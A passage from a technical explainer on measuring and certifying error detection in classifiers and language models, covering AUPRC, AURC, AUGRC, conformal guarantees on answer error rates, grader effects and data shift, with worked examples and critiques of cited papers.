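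The results were weaker on real data. The researchers trained many models on four public data sets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC mildly favoured the group with more positives where the rates differed more. The effect grew with the gap in base rates (rank correlation 0.905 over the eight comparisons).

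For an error detector, the groups might be daytime and night-time photographs. If the classifier makes most of its errors on the night-time photographs, choosing a score by AUPRC could improve the detection of those errors while neglecting daytime ones. Reporting the measures separately for each group would reveal this.

### When AUPRC is the right choice

AUPRC is a good measure when only the top of the ranking matters and false alarms waste a lot of time or money. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing candidate molecules for a drug trial, where only the most promising go on to expensive experiments. A team that can review only 20 alerts a day is in a similar position, because improvements to the ranking below the 20th alert don't affect its work.

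A safety trigger that must catch nearly every error needs a loose threshold, so the mistakes that determine which errors it misses are far down the ranking. AUPRC gives those mistakes little weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for such cases, including early cancer screening, but AUROC weights all ranking mistakes equally, including those at the top that are irrelevant at a loose threshold. If the required recall is known, the precision or false positive rate at that recall is a more direct measure.

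AUPRC is also often noisier than AUROC. Beam simulated detectors on 10,000 cases and compared the smallest improvement each measure could reliably distinguish. AUPRC did better only for excellent detectors, with an AUROC of 0.95, at base rates of 20% or less. Otherwise, its uncertainty was typically about 10% larger on a common scale, and about 30% larger for poor detectors of rare cases. In data on hospital readmissions, where 9% of about 70,000 records were positive, its uncertainty was over 70% larger.

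Beam concludes that even a developer who cares about AUPRC may do better to use AUROC to search for models, then report the AUPRC of the winner. This assumes that better models raise the scores of all positives by the same amount. If an improvement mostly affects the top of the ranking, AUPRC may detect it sooner.

### Different classifiers make different errors

When errors are the positives, each classifier has its own set of positives, so improving a classifier can lower its AUPRC. Suppose retraining corrects the most suspicious of the ten predictions and changes nothing else. The errors are now at ranks 3 and 7 only. At every threshold, the new system accepts no more errors than the old one, and when it accepts everything it makes one fewer. Yet AUPRC falls from 0.70 to 0.31, because the error that was easiest to detect is gone.

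In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) therefore accept such areas as a measure of error detection only within a single model. They also accept them for comparing models in many tests of whether a model detects unfamiliar inputs, since the same inputs are unfamiliar for every model.

AUPRC with errors as positives can be higher for a worse classifier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that it is typically highest at the beginning of training, when the classifier makes many errors that are easy to detect. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) found that differences in AUPRC between models were typically similar to differences in their classification performance, which made it hard to tell better detection from worse accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of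 Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that evaluating this way encourages researchers to design uncertainty methods that reduce accuracy.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, try to correct for the base rate's effect on AUPRC by dividing AUPRC by the base rate. They studied language models that call software tools, and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to detect wrong calls. For most of the models, the classifier's AUPRC was more than 3.5 times the base rate, which is the score expected by chance.

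Dividing by the base rate creates another bias, because the highest possible score is one over the base rate. A perfect detector scores 10 if 10% of the calls are wrong, but only 5 if 20% are. In the study's harder tests, where the detectors faced types of error absent from their training, the divided score rose above 6 for many models, while AUROC was above 0.75, compared with above 0.80 in the easier test. The divided score probably rose because each harder test counted only some types of error as positives, which lowered the base rate.

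Yeats and colleagues describe AUROC as reliable for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but it still depends on which errors a model makes. In the example with ten predictions, retraining also lowers AUROC, from 0.76 to 0.56, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. The study separately reports the false positive rate at 90% recall, which at least shows what share of each model's correct predictions would be flagged when 90% of its errors are caught.

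### Software that disagrees

The AUPRC of a classifier on a given data set depends on the software used to compute it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*. They estimate that more than 3,000 published studies have used these tools. For a classifier that identified one type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells, the tools gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684.

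The tools disagree about how to connect the points of the curve. Tied scores leave the curve with few points and long gaps. A detector that only says "suspicious" or "not suspicious" is the extreme case. If it flags the same 200 of 1,000 predictions as the rule in the earlier example, the only real points on its curve are 42% precision at 84% recall, and 10% precision at 100% recall. The area then depends on the method:

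| How the tool fills the gaps | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Steps, each at the precision of the next point | 0.37 |
| Expected precision if tied cases came in random order | 0.38 |
| Straight lines, starting from 100% precision at zero recall | 0.64 |

The straight line adds area for high precision at low recall, which the detector can't achieve. Its output doesn't rank the 200 flagged predictions by how suspicious they are, so any 20 would have to be chosen at random and would have 42% precision on average. The first two methods avoid this error and differ only slightly in how they treat the last part of the curve.

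The choice can also change which system scores higher. Chen and colleagues used the tools' various settings to recalculate the results of 13 teams in a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team came first in three cases, tenth in four, and last in seven. Drawing straight lines between points on the curve tends to favour detectors with few distinct scores, such as one that counts how many of five repeated answers agree.

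Chen and colleagues recommend naming the tool, its version and its method, reporting more than one method where possible, and avoiding straight lines between tied cases. The tool's name isn't enough because some tools, including the Python library scikit-learn, offer both the straight-line and the step version. Most of the tools gave identical values for AUROC.

### Areas under risk-coverage curves

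To compare whole systems, including their classifiers, researchers of selective prediction usually plot error against coverage. AURC is the area under the curve of selective error:

**AURC = ∫₀¹ (selective error at coverage c) dc**

On a finite sample, the area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of the selective errors for the most trusted prediction, the two most trusted, and so on through the whole sample. Lower values are better. Ashukha and colleagues recommend the equivalent curve for accuracy. They also advise fixing the share of rejected inputs instead of the confidence threshold, because a threshold of 0.9 may reject half the inputs with one model and very few with another.

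AURC averages the selective error over all positions in the ranking, while one minus the AUPRC in the acceptance view averages it only over the positions of the correct predictions. With a perfect ranking, this AUPRC is 1 however many errors the classifier makes, but AURC still rises with the number of errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends AURC because it accounts for both ways a system can prevent undetected errors, by detecting them or by not making them.

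Excess AURC, or e-AURC, subtracts the best value that any ranking could achieve with the same classifier. A perfect ranking makes no errors until it has accepted all the correct predictions. If r is the classifier's overall error rate, integrating from there gives:

**e-AURC = AURC − [r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]**

Anyone implementing this should use the full expression in brackets. *A Call to Reflect* prints two versions with opposite signs, and neither subtracts the optimum.

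The earlier example of 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, had four possible thresholds. If the errors are spread evenly between those thresholds, AURC is 0.0165. The lowest possible AURC is 0.0052, so e-AURC is 0.0113. A random score would have an AURC of 0.10, the overall error rate.

*A Call to Reflect* describes e-AURC as a pure measure of ranking that removes the effect of the classifier's accuracy. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. A random score's ranking is equally useless whatever the classifier's accuracy, yet its e-AURC is 0.095 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and 0.049 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

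### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues also object to AURC itself. A single error among the most trusted predictions raises the selective error at every coverage above its rank, and at very low coverage it raises it enormously. If the most trusted of 1,000 predictions is wrong, the selective error starts at 100%. They propose replacing selective error with the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, which is coverage times selective error. The area under that curve is AUGRC:

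**AUGRC = ∫₀¹ c × (selective error at coverage c) dc**

It is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues derive a simple relation to AUROC and the classifier's accuracy a:

**AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²**

The second term is the value for a perfect ranking. The first is the amount that ranking mistakes add, and dividing it by a(1 − a) gives a measure of ranking alone, which e-AURC was meant to be. Improving either accuracy or ranking always lowers AUGRC. In the running example, AUROC is 0.92, so AUGRC is 0.08 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.0122. This means that, averaged over all levels of coverage, about 12 in 1,000 inputs are accepted but predicted wrongly.

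The next table shows how much one error among 1,000 predictions adds to each area, depending on the error's rank by confidence. Both columns are in thousandths.

| Rank of the error, most trusted first | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the top would raise the AURC in the running example by 41%, but the AUGRC by only 4%. AURC can even give a better score to a system with a less accurate classifier and a worse ranking. Traub and colleagues show this with a made-up ranking of 20 predictions, and then with two methods on CIFAR-10. The method with the more accurate classifier and the better ranking scored worse on AURC because a few of its 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. The images behind those confident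 errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly have measured mistakes in the data.

In a larger benchmark with six data sets and 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking on five of the data sets. The rankings under each measure were stable when the researchers resampled each test set 500 times, so the changes come from the measures themselves. Some of the changes are among scores that perform almost equally. On BREEDS, a set of photographs, one score fell from third place to seventh, but the AUGRC values from fourth to ninth place are within 2% of each other.

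Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, mention the criticism but keep AURC and study how to estimate it. They show that it is an ordinary error rate in which each error has a weight of

**−ln(1 − G)**

where G is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the most trusted 1% has a weight of 4.6. The average weight over all inputs is 1, so AURC redistributes the error rate instead of inflating it.

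This form makes AURC easier to analyse. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual sample calculation approaches the true value as the number of examples n grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). At that rate, going from 1,000 examples to 4,000 cuts the error by about 45%. A simpler approximation from Franc and colleagues doesn't approach the true value and is usually too low. Zhou and colleagues also used their estimates as a training loss. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way had an AURC of 0.045, compared with 0.050 after ordinary training, but the simpler approximation did just as well there.

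Better estimation makes AURC more precise but doesn't settle whether its weights are right. A confident error still counts about ten times as much as one at median confidence. This has some merit when the target is strict, because a few confident errors can rule out every threshold that would otherwise meet it. But the extra weight comes largely from very low levels of coverage that few systems would use. AUGRC gives low coverage little influence, which also makes it less sensitive to the errors that matter for a strict target. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range of coverage when a user knows it.

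### From an area to a threshold

An area averages over thresholds, so it doesn't show which threshold to use or how well the best one will perform. Two scores with the same area can suit different targets. Let score A be the one in the running example, and let score B rank the same classifier's 1,000 predictions, with the same 100 errors. Score B ranks 84 of the errors as the least trusted predictions but scatters the other 16 evenly among the correct ones.

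| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUGRC | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
| AURC | 0.0165 | 0.0210 |
| AUPRC, correct predictions as positives | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| AUPRC, errors as positives | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Coverage at 2% selective error | 80% | 92% |
| Coverage at 1% selective error | 64% | 0% |

AUROC and AUGRC don't distinguish the two scores. AURC and the acceptance-view AUPRC rank A above B, while the alarm-view AUPRC ranks B far above A. Neither ranking is right for both target error rates. At a 2% target, B lets the system accept 12 percentage points more of the inputs than A does. At a 1% target, B is useless because the 16 scattered errors keep the selective error near 1.7% however strict the threshold is.

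The full risk-coverage curve would show this immediately, and publishing it takes no more data than calculating the area. Areas are useful during development, when a researcher has to choose among dozens of scores and has no target yet. Once there is a target, it is better to compare the coverage each score achieves at that target. Even a score with a good area needs its threshold certified on separate labelled data.

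## Can the error rate of a language model's answers be guaranteed?

A language model's answers can go through the same threshold rule as an image classifier's labels. The same binomial bound applies once each calibration answer has been marked right or wrong and given an uncertainty score. Marking and scoring are harder when the answers are free text.

### Marking and scoring free text

Two correct answers to the same question can use different words, so a grader, usually a program with its own cut-off, has to decide whether an answer matches the reference. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, and counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by F1, is at least 0.5. This rule accepts "in 1915" when the reference is "in 1914", because half of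 the words match. It also rejects "ten" when the reference is "10", because no words match.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) judge short answers with a different overlap measure, ROUGE-L, and a cut-off of 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Their paper, *Conformal Alignment*, also studies machine-written reports on chest X-rays. A program called CheXbert extracts 14 yes-or-no findings from the machine's report and from a radiologist's, and the machine's report passes if at least 12 agree.

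The uncertainty score can come from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It can also come from sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they differ. Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, measures the variation after grouping samples that mean the same thing. If seven of ten samples name Paris and three name Lyon, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0, whether or not they are right. A third option is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be correct. Training a probe requires labelled answers.

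### Three promises about wrong answers

Researchers have attached three different guarantees to rules of this kind, and each treats a bad calibration set differently. With α for the target, the high-probability guarantee is the one that Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed at:

**P( P(wrong | accepted) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ**

At most a share δ of calibration sets may lead to a threshold that is too loose.

The average guarantee pools all calibration sets and all future questions:

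**P(wrong and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ α**

Suppose that half of all calibration sets give a threshold that accepts 40% of answers with a 5% error rate, and the other half give one that accepts 60% with a 12% error rate. The pooled error rate is (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 12%) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 9.2%, so the average guarantee holds for a 10% target. The high-probability guarantee fails badly, because half of all calibration sets give a threshold with an error rate above 10%.

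The batch guarantee concerns a group of new answers from which a procedure selects some to use:

**E[ wrong answers selected / answers selected ] ≤ α**

The left side is the false discovery rate averaged over batches, with the fraction counted as 0 when the procedure selects nothing. A procedure that selected nothing in nine batches out of ten, and only wrong answers in the tenth, would therefore satisfy this guarantee at 10% even though its pooled error rate would be 100%.

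### Control with high probability

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound, at δ = 0.05, to question answering and looks for the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. It does not correct for testing many thresholds, on the grounds that selective error typically rises as the threshold loosens.

A search that stops at the first failure, as in fixed-sequence testing, needs no correction. The formula in *COIN* requires every stricter threshold to pass too. Read literally, though, it would accept nothing, because the strictest threshold accepts only one calibration answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. The paper describes the calculation as finding the largest threshold that passes, whether or not the stricter ones do, and that search does need a correction.

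CIC, a very similar method, has the same gap in a more obvious form. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove their theorem for a fixed grid of thresholds with δ divided among them, but their experiments use an algorithm the theorem doesn't cover. That algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and returns the loosest one that passes. They call this fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure, but their algorithm continues. The same uncorrected search was unreliable in the simulations on selecting low-risk cancer patients.

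Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on two sets of questions, with semantic entropy from ten samples as the score, and repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data. The table shows four of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Error with no abstention | Error at 10% target | Coverage | Error at 5% target | Coverage | Splits with no threshold at 5% |
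|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 87% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 9.0% | 62% | 4.0% | 18% | 34 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 61% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 |

Qwen2.5-3B makes fewer mistakes than LLaMA-3.1-8B, but at a 5% target error rate it has less than half the coverage, presumably because its entropy scores are worse at separating right from wrong among the answers it is most confident in.

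Vicuna-13B is a real example of the problem Balaji described. Only 14 of its 100 splits produced a threshold at the 5% target, and their test error averaged 5.5%. The guarantee may still hold, because the other 86 splits, which ended in abstention, count as successes. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-text answers, one of Vicuna-7B's 100 splits produced a threshold, with a test error of 5.7%.

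These averages are also weak evidence about δ, because a high-probability guarantee concerns the share of splits whose error exceeds the target. For Qwen2.5-14B at the 10% target, the error averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the errors are normally distributed across splits, about one in eight splits exceeded 10% on the test data. Part of that spread comes from chance in the test sets rather than the thresholds. Dong and Shinnou don't report how many splits exceeded the target.

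The results for COIN indirectly show how often runs exceeded the target error rate. Wang and colleagues report power, the share of correct answers that the rule accepts, and score a run as zero if its test error exceeds the target. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a 25% target, power was 92% with Hoeffding's bound and 79% with Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's bound is looser, so it can never certify a more lenient threshold than Clopper–Pearson, and the Clopper–Pearson runs must have accepted at least as many correct answers. The 13-point difference must therefore come from runs scored as zero, so at least about 13% of the Clopper–Pearson runs exceeded the target on test data, compared with a δ of 5%. Noise in the test sets again accounts for some of these runs.

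With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target error rate, COIN's average test error was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. Power on CommonsenseQA was 85%, but the zeros make this figure lower than the share of correct answers that the rule actually let through.

### Control on average, and why it is harder than it looks

Linear expectation constraints (LEC), another 2026 method, targets the average guarantee to recover some of the coverage lost to the binomial bound's safety margin. LEC assigns a loss of 1 − α to each accepted wrong answer, −α to each accepted right answer, and 0 to each withheld answer. The expected loss is zero or less exactly when the pooled error rate is at most α, so LEC doesn't need to estimate a ratio. It chooses the loosest threshold at which the calibration losses add up to −1 or less.

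The difficulty is that selective error can rise as the threshold tightens, as Park noted. Take a target of 20% and six answers, from most to least trusted, of which only the second is wrong:

| Answers accepted | Last one accepted | Selective error | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | −0.2 |
| 2 | wrong | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | right | 33% | +0.4 |
| 4 | right | 25% | +0.2 |
| 5 | right | 20% | 0.0 |
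| 6 | right | 17% | −0.2 |

Tightening the threshold from six answers to two withholds four correct answers and keeps the wrong one, so the error rate triples.

This breaks the proof behind conformal risk control, the standard method for guarantees on average. The proof covers losses that can only fall as the threshold tightens, and it runs as follows:

1. Add the new question to the n calibration questions, as if its label were known, and find the loosest threshold at which all n + 1 together meet the target.
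2. The real method doesn't know the new label and assumes the worst, so its threshold is never looser than that one.
3. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss on the new question. Its expected loss is therefore no higher than at the threshold from step 1, where the new question is interchangeable with the others and the average meets the target.

LEC's loss fails at step 3 because the loss on a correct answer rises from −α to 0 when a tighter threshold withholds that answer.

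The proof has a gap, and the result is also false. Zhiyuan Wang, the first author of LEC and *COIN*, published a counterexample with a partly different team in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a population in which the most trusted 10% of answers are right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. For a target error rate of 20%, a threshold is safe only if it accepts up to 12.5% of answers, or between 50% and 62.5%. With 25 calibration answers, LEC finds a threshold 46% of the time and abstains otherwise. Wang and colleagues added up all 3,276 ways in which the 25 answers can fall into the four bands and calculated an exact pooled error rate of 20.8%, which is above the target.

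The counterexample shows that LEC has no general finite-sample guarantee, but it doesn't show that LEC fails everywhere. The excess error is under one percentage point and occurs in an artificial population with a tiny calibration set.

Their correction, SC-LEC, begins with an anchor, which is a strict threshold certified on separate data. The anchor has a reserve:

**η = coverage × (α − selective error)**

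For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, the anchor accepted 67% of answers with a 5.4% error rate. With a 20% target, its reserve was 0.67 × (0.20 − 0.054), or about 0.098, and the statistical allowance for certifying it reduced this to about 0.082. The method may then loosen the threshold past at most h further calibration scores. A new question falls among those h scores with probability at most h / (n + 1), and in the worst case it adds a loss of 1 − α. The reserve covers the risk if

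**(1 − α) × h / (n + 1) ≤ η**

apart from a factor that is practically 1 in this case. With about 2,740 calibration questions, h comes to 279. Within that window, the method takes the loosest threshold at which the calibration losses add up to zero or less.

The table gives coverage, with selective error in brackets, at a 20% target. SC-D is the less conservative of two versions of the correction.

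| Questions and model | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100% (16.0%) | 67% (5.4%) | 78% (7.8%) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (10.4%) | 81% (4.1%) | 93% (7.8%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 64% (20.2%) | 37% (9.9%) | 39% (10.4%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 35% (19.9%) | 0.4% (12.2%) | 0.4% (12.2%) |

The top two rows are easy cases because those models are wrong on less than 20% of questions, so they could have answered everything and still met the target. SC-D still withheld 22% of the answers in the first row and 7% in the second. On CommonsenseQA, 23% of the answers it added to the anchor's were wrong, which is above the target, but the reserve was more than enough to cover them. On TriviaQA, the reserve was so small that SC-D could add hardly any answers.

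SC-D does less well against Learn then Test. Wang and colleagues ran two versions of Learn then Test on the same 60 combinations of model, questions and target, and both had higher coverage than SC-D in 51 of them. Learn then Test also gives the high-probability guarantee, which is usually more useful, so there is currently little reason to accept a guarantee that holds only on average.

### Control on average in the long run

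Lin and Dong also start from LEC's loss, but their guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. Their method, A-CRC-QA, adds a small correction of (1 − α) / (n + 1) to the average loss and accepts a threshold only if it and every stricter threshold satisfy the constraint. This is meant to rule out thresholds that pass only because of a lucky run of correct answers.

They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at a 15% target on CoQA and on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The figures are averages over the two models and 100 splits:

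| Questions | Method | Selective error | Coverage | Splits above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Clopper–Pearson | 12.4% | 39% | 2.5% |
| CoQA | A-CRC-QA | 14.3% | 46% | 12.5% |
| CoQA | LEC | 14.8% | 50% | 25.5% |
| MedMCQA | Clopper–Pearson | 11.8% | 51% | 1.5% |
| MedMCQA | A-CRC-QA | 13.8% | 59% | 8% |
| MedMCQA | LEC | 14.6% | 62% | 19% |

In these results, dropping the high-probability guarantee raises coverage by about 7 points, but the error rate at the chosen threshold then exceeds the target on roughly one split in ten instead of one in fifty.

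The numbers are open to doubt because the method as printed would almost never accept an answer. The strictest threshold accepts one answer, whose loss is at best −0.15, and the correction adds about 0.85. Unless at least six answers tie for the most trusted score, that threshold fails, and so does every looser one. The experiments must have had such ties or used a variant of the rule.

The paper also tests a version of A-CRC-QA without the condition on stricter thresholds. This version is nearly identical to LEC, but requires the calibration losses to add up to about −0.85 instead of −1. On CoQA, it exceeded the target error rate on 65% of splits, against 25.5% for LEC, and had 6 points more coverage. A difference of 0.15 in a sum over 1,000 questions can't plausibly explain such large gaps. Until someone reproduces the results, the table is weak evidence for A-CRC-QA.

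### Control over a batch

Conformal Alignment, the method of Gui and colleagues, applies when many new answers arrive together and the user wants to pick out the trustworthy ones. It trains a small model on some of the labelled answers to predict whether an answer will pass the grader. For each new answer, it then counts the wrong calibration answers that the small model trusts at least as much, and computes

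**p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1)**

A low p-value means that wrong answers rarely look this good. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m new answers by p-value from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk / m, and selects the first k answers.

Suppose there are 199 calibration answers, 100 new answers and a 10% target. Five wrong calibration answers score at least as high as the 40th new answer, so its p is 6/200 = 0.03. This passes because it is below the limit at that position, 0.1 × 40/100 = 0.04. In effect, the procedure estimates that about 3 of the 100 new answers are wrong and score this high, and 3 in 40 is within the target. If eleven wrong calibration answers score at least as high as the 50th new answer, its p is 0.06, which is over the limit of 0.05. The procedure then selects the top 40 answers, provided that no answer ranked below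 the 40th passes.

The cut-off depends on the rest of the batch, so the same answer can pass in one batch and fail in another that contains fewer trustworthy answers. The method suits a hospital that processes a day's reports together, but not a chatbot that has to decide on each answer as it comes.

On TriviaQA, Gui and colleagues selected answers from batches of 500 questions and repeated the experiment 500 times. The average share of wrong answers among the selected answers stayed within the target at every level from 5% to 95%. At the 5% target, the procedure selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, or roughly 40% of all its answers. It selected almost none from OPT-13B, an older model that was wrong about half the time. A few hundred labelled answers were enough for good results. A cruder rule asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct and accepted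 anything above one minus the target. This rule let through too many errors because the models were overconfident.

Conformal Alignment looks much weaker in the *COIN* experiments. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target error rate, its power was 49%, compared with 85% for COIN. The scoring probably explains much of the gap. A method that holds the error rate at the target on average will exceed it in about half of all runs, and Wang and colleagues score those runs as zero, so such a method would lose about half of its measured power even if its selection were perfect.

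### Confident errors

The uncertainty score limits how many answers any of these methods can accept. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong answers that a model gives every time. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of medical and biomedical questions. They scored uncertainty with semantic entropy and two related measures. They also trained a probe to predict correctness from the model's activations, and combined it with each entropy score.

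Neither kind of score was best for every model. The figures below are AUROC on TriviaQA, with wrong answers as the positives:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

With Qwen3 4B, a large group of answers had an entropy of essentially zero, and some of them were wrong. An entropy threshold has to accept all of such a group or none of it. For example, if 40% of a model's answers have zero entropy and 12% of those are wrong, no threshold can meet a 5% error target at any coverage above zero. The probe gave different scores to answers within the group, and the wrong ones often had scores indicating higher risk.

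Phillips and colleagues measure the practical effect with target calibration error. For each target α, they choose the loosest threshold whose observed error on held-out data is at most α, without any statistical bound, and measure the selective error R(α) on test data. Then:

**target calibration error = average of |R(α) − α| over targets from 5% to 30%**

On the biomedical questions, selecting Ministral 8B's answers by entropy score never brought the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage. At strict targets, the actual error rate was far above the one requested. Adding the probe lowered the minimum achievable error rate and brought the actual rates closer to the targets. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe improved the ranking and the target calibration error for most scores and question sets. The main exception was semantic entropy on the harder medical set, where the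 probe gave no reliable improvement. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers fitted the combined score on the same data as the probe.

Target calibration error can be misleading in a safety setting because it gives the same score to error rates of 3% and 7% when the target is 5%, although only the 7% rate exceeds the target. A certified threshold has a nonzero target calibration error by design, because its bound keeps the true error below the target.

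When a rule accepts nothing, R(α) is undefined, and Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate. A system that abstains on every question at every target therefore gets the same score as one that answers everything. If the model is wrong on 30% of questions, both systems have a target calibration error of 12.5 percentage points, even though the one that abstains never gives a wrong answer. Reports of this measure should always include coverage.

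AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either. In Wang and colleagues' SC-LEC experiments, AUROC was similar on TriviaQA (0.79 to 0.84) and CommonsenseQA (0.80 to 0.85). But at the 20% target, Qwen2.5-7B had a certifiable anchor on all 100 splits of CommonsenseQA and on only 2 of TriviaQA. Certification depends on a large group of highly trusted answers with few errors among them, whereas AUROC describes the whole ranking.

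### What the grader measures

The calibration data contain the grader's marks, so the guarantee is about answers that the grader would mark wrong. Let e be the true error rate among accepted answers. If the grader passes a share f of the wrong ones and fails a share g of the right ones, then

**graded error = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × g**

Suppose the graded error is 5% and the grader never fails a right answer. If it passes 30% of the wrong ones, the true error rate is 0.05 / 0.7, or 7.1%. If it passes 60%, the true rate is 12.5%. Failing right answers has the opposite effect. If the grader passes 30% of wrong answers but also fails 3% of right ones, a graded error of 5% corresponds to a true error rate of only 3%, and the rule withholds more answers than it needs to.

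The grader's error rates on accepted answers are the ones that matter, and they may differ from its average error rates. Answers are accepted when the model's confidence was high, so the wrong ones may be unusually plausible. If the grader is another language model with similar training, it may make the same mistakes.

Two experiments give a rough idea of how much the measured error rate depends on the grader. Wang and colleagues, who tested COIN, and Dong and Shinnou, who tested CIC, both used Qwen2.5-14B. Their overall error rates on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, were almost the same, at 16.5% and 16.8%. On TriviaQA, both graded answers by their similarity to a reference sentence, but the COIN experiments required a similarity of 0.7 and the CIC experiments 0.6. Under the stricter grader, 19% of the answers COIN accepted at its loosest target were still counted as wrong. Under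 the more lenient one, only 8.8% of all answers were counted as wrong, so CIC accepted 99.9% of them at a 10% target. Prompts and question samples may also have differed, but the close agreement on CommonsenseQA suggests that the graders explain much of the gap. Whether at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong would then depend on the similarity threshold.

For the X-ray reports, the guarantee is that CheXbert would find agreement on at least 12 of 14 findings in approved reports at the promised rate, so a report that misses two findings can pass. Gui and colleagues write that approved reports would match a human expert's reading at that rate, but they acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest using human labels instead.

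A designer who can't afford human labels for the whole calibration set can still bound the true error rate. The grader would either fail or pass each wrong accepted answer. The guarantee limits the wrong answers it would fail to a fraction α of accepted answers, and people can estimate how many it would pass by checking a fresh random sample of accepted answers that the grader passed. If they find 5 errors in 500, the upper bound at δ = 0.05 is 2.1%. If α is 5%, the true error rate is then at most 7.1%, and the chance that this bound fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the guarantee and the sample bound.

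If the target error rate is 5%, using human labels throughout may be affordable. Certifying a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no errors, and human graders would probably make mistakes more than 0.1% of the time.

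## Does the threshold still hold when the data change?

A certified threshold comes with an upper bound on the error rate, calculated from the number of errors on calibration examples. The bound holds for the population that supplied those examples, and applying it to future inputs requires assuming that they come from the same population. When the data change, that assumption fails. The bound is still true of the old population, but the system now receives inputs from a different one. More examples from the old population would tighten the bound without making it apply to the new one.

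### Four kinds of change

With the threshold fixed, selective error can rise because risky inputs make up more of the accepted ones, or because errors become more likely on the same inputs. Four kinds of change can cause this:

| Change | Example | Effect on accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | A tumour classifier moves from a screening clinic to a cancer hospital | The class with more errors becomes more common |
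| Inputs | A hospital buys a new scanner | Hard or unfamiliar images become more common |
| New classes | A wildlife camera photographs a species that isn't on the label list | Every accepted prediction for the new class is wrong |
| Manipulation | Someone alters an image to change its label | The attacker chooses inputs that pass the threshold |

In the first row, suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of accepted malignant images and 0.5% of accepted benign ones. If 10% of the accepted images are malignant, the selective error is just under 1%. If 40% are, it rises to 2.3%, even though the error rate within each class is unchanged. The base-rate formula for precision describes the same effect.

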